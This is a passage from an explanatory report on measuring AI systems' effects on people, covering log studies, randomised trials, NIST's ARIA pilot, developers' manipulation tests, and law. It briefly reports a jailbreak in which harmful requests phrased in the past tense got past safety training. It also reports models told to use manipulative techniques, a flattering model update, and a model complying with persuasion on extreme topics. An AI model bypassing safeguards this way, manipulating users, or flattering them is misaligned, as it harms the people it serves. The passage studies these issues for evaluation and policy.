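| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

WildChat's light users differed more from Copilot's light users than Copilot's heavy users did, so giving light users more weight in an analysis of WildChat would not make it resemble Copilot. WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so one person using a phone and an office computer may count as two. Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it was attached to a search engine and attracted many simple factual look-ups. A company has to look at its own logs to learn about its own users.

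The product can also change during a study. Kireyev matched conversations to exact model versions, yet in his largest groups the overall refusal rate tripled while the logs were being collected. Adjusting for the date hardly altered his estimates, but he could check this only where the logs recorded dates. Random assignment protects better against this problem because a change that reaches both groups at once doesn't favour either. Velez and colleagues added economic news to their platform during the study, but they added it for everyone, so the comparison stayed fair. The final exposure figure of 60% applies to the altered platform.

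Dropout can bias the comparison unless the same kinds of people leave each group. Equal response rates are a good sign but not enough, because people could leave the treatment group because they dislike the treatment, while an equal number leave the control group out of boredom. Velez and colleagues therefore also compared the politics, age and earlier habits of those who stayed, and found no significant differences between the groups.

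In the Copilot records, heavy users differ from light users from the start. Habits also form quickly. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno found that wording from WildChat users' earliest sessions was 5 to 50 times as likely to recur later. Researchers can reduce the risk of an unbalanced comparison by grouping people by past activity, assigning them at random within each group, and reporting results for light and heavy users separately.

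Participants' knowledge that they are in a study is harder to correct for. Both groups in the persuasion experiment had read the same warning about persuasion, so the comparison between them is fair. But the experiment doesn't show how much more the hidden arguments would have persuaded people who suspected nothing.

### Consent and harm

Velez and colleagues warned participants about persuasion without naming the topic, and ethics offices at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full review. The researchers also set up instant alerts for unsafe conversations. In the social media test, the chatbot had hidden instructions to drop its advocacy at once if a user showed any sign of distress. Such precautions matter more when people don't know exactly what the researchers are testing.

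When people have not agreed to take part in a trial, a reasonable rule is that a company may compare only versions it would be willing to give to everyone and describe openly afterwards. This allows tests of two positions for a reminder or two polite wordings of a refusal, but excludes hidden political persuasion and invented identities like those in the Zurich experiment on Reddit. The rule isn't enough by itself, because OpenAI was willing to give everyone its flattering update. A trial also needs a limit, set in advance, on how much harm the company will tolerate before stopping.

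Whether a model refuses a dangerous request is much harder to randomise. Randomising it would mean helping half of the people who ask for help with violence, for example. Their consent would not make this acceptable, because the people they might hurt have not consented. Randomly refusing harmless requests avoids that danger but withholds help. If the woman with the headache asks how many painkillers are safe, a random refusal could lead her to guess. Researchers can instead vary the wording of refusals the model would give anyway, or study refusals that have already happened.

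Using past conversations also raises questions of consent. The people in the public collections agreed to the release of their chats, but Kireyev acknowledges that they did not specifically expect this kind of research. He published labels and scores, with only a few short excerpts from the conversations. He also warns that a company could use his method to keep users engaged by refusing fewer harmful requests.

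### NIST's attempt to combine the methods

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, tests the same AI application in three ways in its ARIA programme. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms what an application can do, red teaming tries to make it fail, and field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The tasks were planning a trip, planning a meal, and discussing a television series without giving away the plot.

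Any adult living in the United States could join the red teaming, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). The scores published in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) are based on ratings from only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, plus expert assessments of 196 sessions. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application doesn't do its job reliably.

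| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Model testing made A and B look less risky than field testing did, and C much riskier. NIST took the worst of the three scores as the overall result, so C's overall score of 6.30 came entirely from the scripted prompts used in model testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the field testers may have missed C's faults, that C may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or that the script was unlike real meal planning. The script included repeated questions about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one request for them "the more raw, the better". The high scores came from small samples, and NIST had not yet calculated margins of error, so the pilot can't show which explanation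 is right.

The field score for B is an average that hides the gap between the experts' 3.58 and the testers' own 5.00, which is exactly neutral on these questions. In the detailed scores published by NIST (2025), the typical tester strongly disagreed that B had revealed spoilers, while the experts scored B's rule-breaking in field tests at 3.26. The experts also counted information that B should have given but withheld. But someone who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, so it is worth collecting both kinds of judgement.

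The pilot's field testing was closer to a controlled study than to deployment. NIST describes the conditions as "pseudo-real world". Testers could choose their own topic in a practice session, but the instructions for the main tasks began with phrases like "Suppose you want to plan a meal". The questionnaire then asked how likely they were to cook the meal. It would have been a better test of how C behaves in ordinary use to let the same people use the meal planner at home for a month, then find out what they actually cooked and whether it suited their diets.

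## How far a release decision can rest on earlier tests

In NIST's pilot, one meal planner received a much higher risk score in scripted tests than in field testing. Before using either score to decide on a release, a company would have to work out which claim that score supports, because evidence for one claim can be nearly useless for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
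| The model can persuade people | A controlled study with people, in which researchers try hard to make the model persuasive | Treating a weak attempt that failed as proof that the model can't do it |
| It will do so at a certain rate | Its replies to a representative sample of conversations, and a forecast that someone checks after release | Taking the rate from prompts chosen to be difficult |
| People will be affected | The effect on people who are exposed, and the share of users exposed | Assuming that every user gets what the participants got |
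| A safeguard will work | Attempts to defeat it in the finished product, and a count of the harmless requests it blocks | Testing only the obvious forms of a harmful request |

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in pre-deployment evaluations and how they behave in the real world, and gives three reasons for it. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they claim to, for example because a model can find shortcuts to the answers in a multiple-choice test. Good benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use. Testers also can't anticipate every failure. In one case, researchers got past a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

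For the second reason, Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment. But the study's researchers found the errors with their own tests, so the example shows that the standard benchmarks missed them.

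Better benchmarks would help with the first problem, and replaying representative conversations helps with the second. Testing alone can't solve the third, because nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't thought of. The replay method of Williams and colleagues therefore includes another search, after release, for kinds of misbehaviour missing from the original list.

Developers can reply that many tests were never meant to predict behaviour in ordinary use. A crash test, for example, measures how well a car protects its passengers, not how often people crash. Williams and colleagues accept this and still consider traditional evaluations crucial for finding rare, severe failures. This justifies running stress tests, but it doesn't justify quoting a stress-test score as if it were a failure rate in use. A clean result also doesn't show that severe failures are absent. Bengio and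 colleagues warn that red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

### How developers test for manipulation

In September 2025, Google announced an explicit threshold for manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls this threshold exploratory. It considers the manipulation risk from a model below the threshold acceptable. It may release a model that reaches the threshold only after judging the remaining risk acceptable, considering the safeguards, the scale of the release and what rival models can already do.

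Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 British participants from Prolific. Some read flashcards arguing for one side of an issue, while others talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the model had not reached the framework's threshold and was acceptable to release.

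The comparison with the older model is weak evidence that persuasiveness had not increased. At most 421 people talked to each model. With groups of that size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points on an outcome that half of people show, and would probably miss a smaller one. Google allows for some uncertainty by applying safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

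In a later and much larger set of studies, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google's researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model, or read flashcards instead. When the model was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, 30.3% of its replies about public policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were often about equally effective, so counting manipulative replies poorly predicts how many people will change their minds.

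The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A British study of a few hundred people is therefore a narrow basis for a worldwide release. The larger studies also did not closely resemble situations in which people suffer real harm, since the researchers invented the investment funds, supplements and charities, and participants risked only a small bonus. King (2026) cautions in the studies' announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that the results "do not necessarily predict real-world behaviors".

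A threshold for what a model can do also doesn't cover what it will agree to do. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas on subjects such as radicalisation, but not whether they would succeed. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, although Google has the most explicit threshold of the companies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses manipulation at length, including with outside testers, but its tests of safeguards against misuse concern cyberattacks and weapons.

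The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. The April 2025 version dropped it and limited the framework to severe harms that would be sudden or irreversible. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In hindsight, the eight-week experiment with voters gives this decision some support, at least for arguments slipped into everyday use. But a company that doesn't regularly test persuasion on people could be slow to notice if a new model is much more persuasive.

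OpenAI does test for some other effects on people. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests, although these tests grade the model's replies, not people's reactions to them. Similarly, the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and AI research but not for persuasion, and Anthropic's system cards report how Claude responds to simulated users who mention self-harm or want help with an influence campaign. Anthropic did measure persuasion on people in 2024, using written arguments. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses.

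In each case the company mostly judges its own evidence. A review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment. Pre-release studies therefore can't directly measure the harm the Act covers, and companies have to argue from much smaller effects.

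Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply, and names harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always assess. Companies that sign the code report on a model's risks to the Commission at release, then continue to monitor the model. They must report a death linked to the model within 10 days of learning of the link, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2025) published an example of a company framework based on the code, with sections on monitoring after release and independent assessors.

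Incident reports work best for harms that somebody notices and traces to a chatbot. A slight political slant that reaches thousands of voters would produce no obvious incident, so a company would find it only by looking for it.

Some US states have laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and to disclose in certain circumstances that the user is talking to an AI. As passed, California's law also requires annual reports from July 2027 on how many crisis referrals a chatbot has made.

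Neither law requires a company to study effects on people before release, and the referral count may be a poor measure of those effects afterwards. Without making anyone safer, a chatbot that repeats a hotline number every time the user declines help could generate more referrals than one that asks what is stopping the user from calling.

### A release decision from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to put a new model into an assistant with 20 million users, eight weeks before an election (the numbers are invented). It worries that the model sometimes gives slanted answers about a ballot measure.

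1. **Laboratory result.** In a controlled study, voters ask about the measure and receive either a slanted or a balanced answer. The slanted answer raises the share who agree with its side by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 3 to 9.
2. **Exposure estimate.** Past logs suggest that 5% of users, or one million people, will ask about the measure before the vote. In a replay of earlier questions, 2% of the new model's answers are slanted. The forecast is therefore that 20,000 people will get a slanted answer and about 1,200 will change their view.
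3. **Threshold for withdrawal.** The company decides that it will not accept more than 3,000 changed views. To be cautious, it assumes the largest plausible effect, 9 points. The limit is then 3,000 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.09), or 3.3% of answers.
4. **Staged release.** A random 1% of users get the new model for a week. If questions arrive evenly and each person asks once, 1,250 of these users will ask about the measure.
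5. **Monitored rate.** Reviewers check all 1,250 answers for slant.

The 1% of users must be chosen at random for their rate to apply to everyone else. Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Such a staged release limits misuse, but security experts' conversations would be a poor guide to what ordinary voters ask.

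The reviewers should find about 25 slanted answers if the forecast is right, and about 42 if the true rate is 3.3%. The actual count will vary by chance, so the company also has to decide beforehand how many slanted answers will make it withdraw the model.

| Withdraw the model at | Chance of withdrawing it needlessly (true rate 2%) | Chance of missing the problem (true rate 3.3%) |
|---|---|---|
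| 30 slanted answers | 18% | 2% |
| 32 slanted answers | 10% | 5% |
| 35 slanted answers | 3% | 13% |

The best cutoff depends on how bad each mistake is. If they are equally bad and the two rates are equally likely, 32 is the best of these cutoffs. If missing the problem is nine times as bad as a needless withdrawal, 30 is best, even though the company would then withdraw an acceptable model almost one time in five.

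The lower cutoff makes sense for an election because the company can release the model again a week later, but nobody can rerun the vote. The small first stage also limits the damage from a mistake. At a rate of 3.3% and an effect of 9 points, releasing the model to 1% of users for a week would change about four people's views, compared with 375 if everyone had it. If the first week goes well, the company can move to 10% of users, which would bring 12,500 answers in a week, enough to tell the two rates apart easily.

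Overestimating a risk can also hurt people. If the old model gives more wrong voting deadlines than the new one, some people lose their vote with every week of delay. A company that makes its assistant refuse all questions about the ballot measure avoids the slant but sends voters elsewhere, possibly to a worse source. If a new medical assistant would replace one that makes more dangerous errors, delaying it needlessly could do more harm than releasing it mistakenly, and a higher cutoff would be right. Governments face a similar choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

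The staged release lets the company measure how often the model slants its answers instead of forecasting it, but the company must still rely on the laboratory estimate of how much a slanted answer changes people's views. Only 2% of the people who ask would get a slanted answer, so a 6-point effect on them averages 0.12 points across everyone who asks. Detecting that by surveying users of the old and new models would take about 2.7 million people in each group, and only one million will ask before the election. If the true effect is 20 points rather than the 6 estimated in the controlled study, the company could monitor every answer correctly, stay below its 3.3% threshold and still change more than twice as many views as it had decided to accept.
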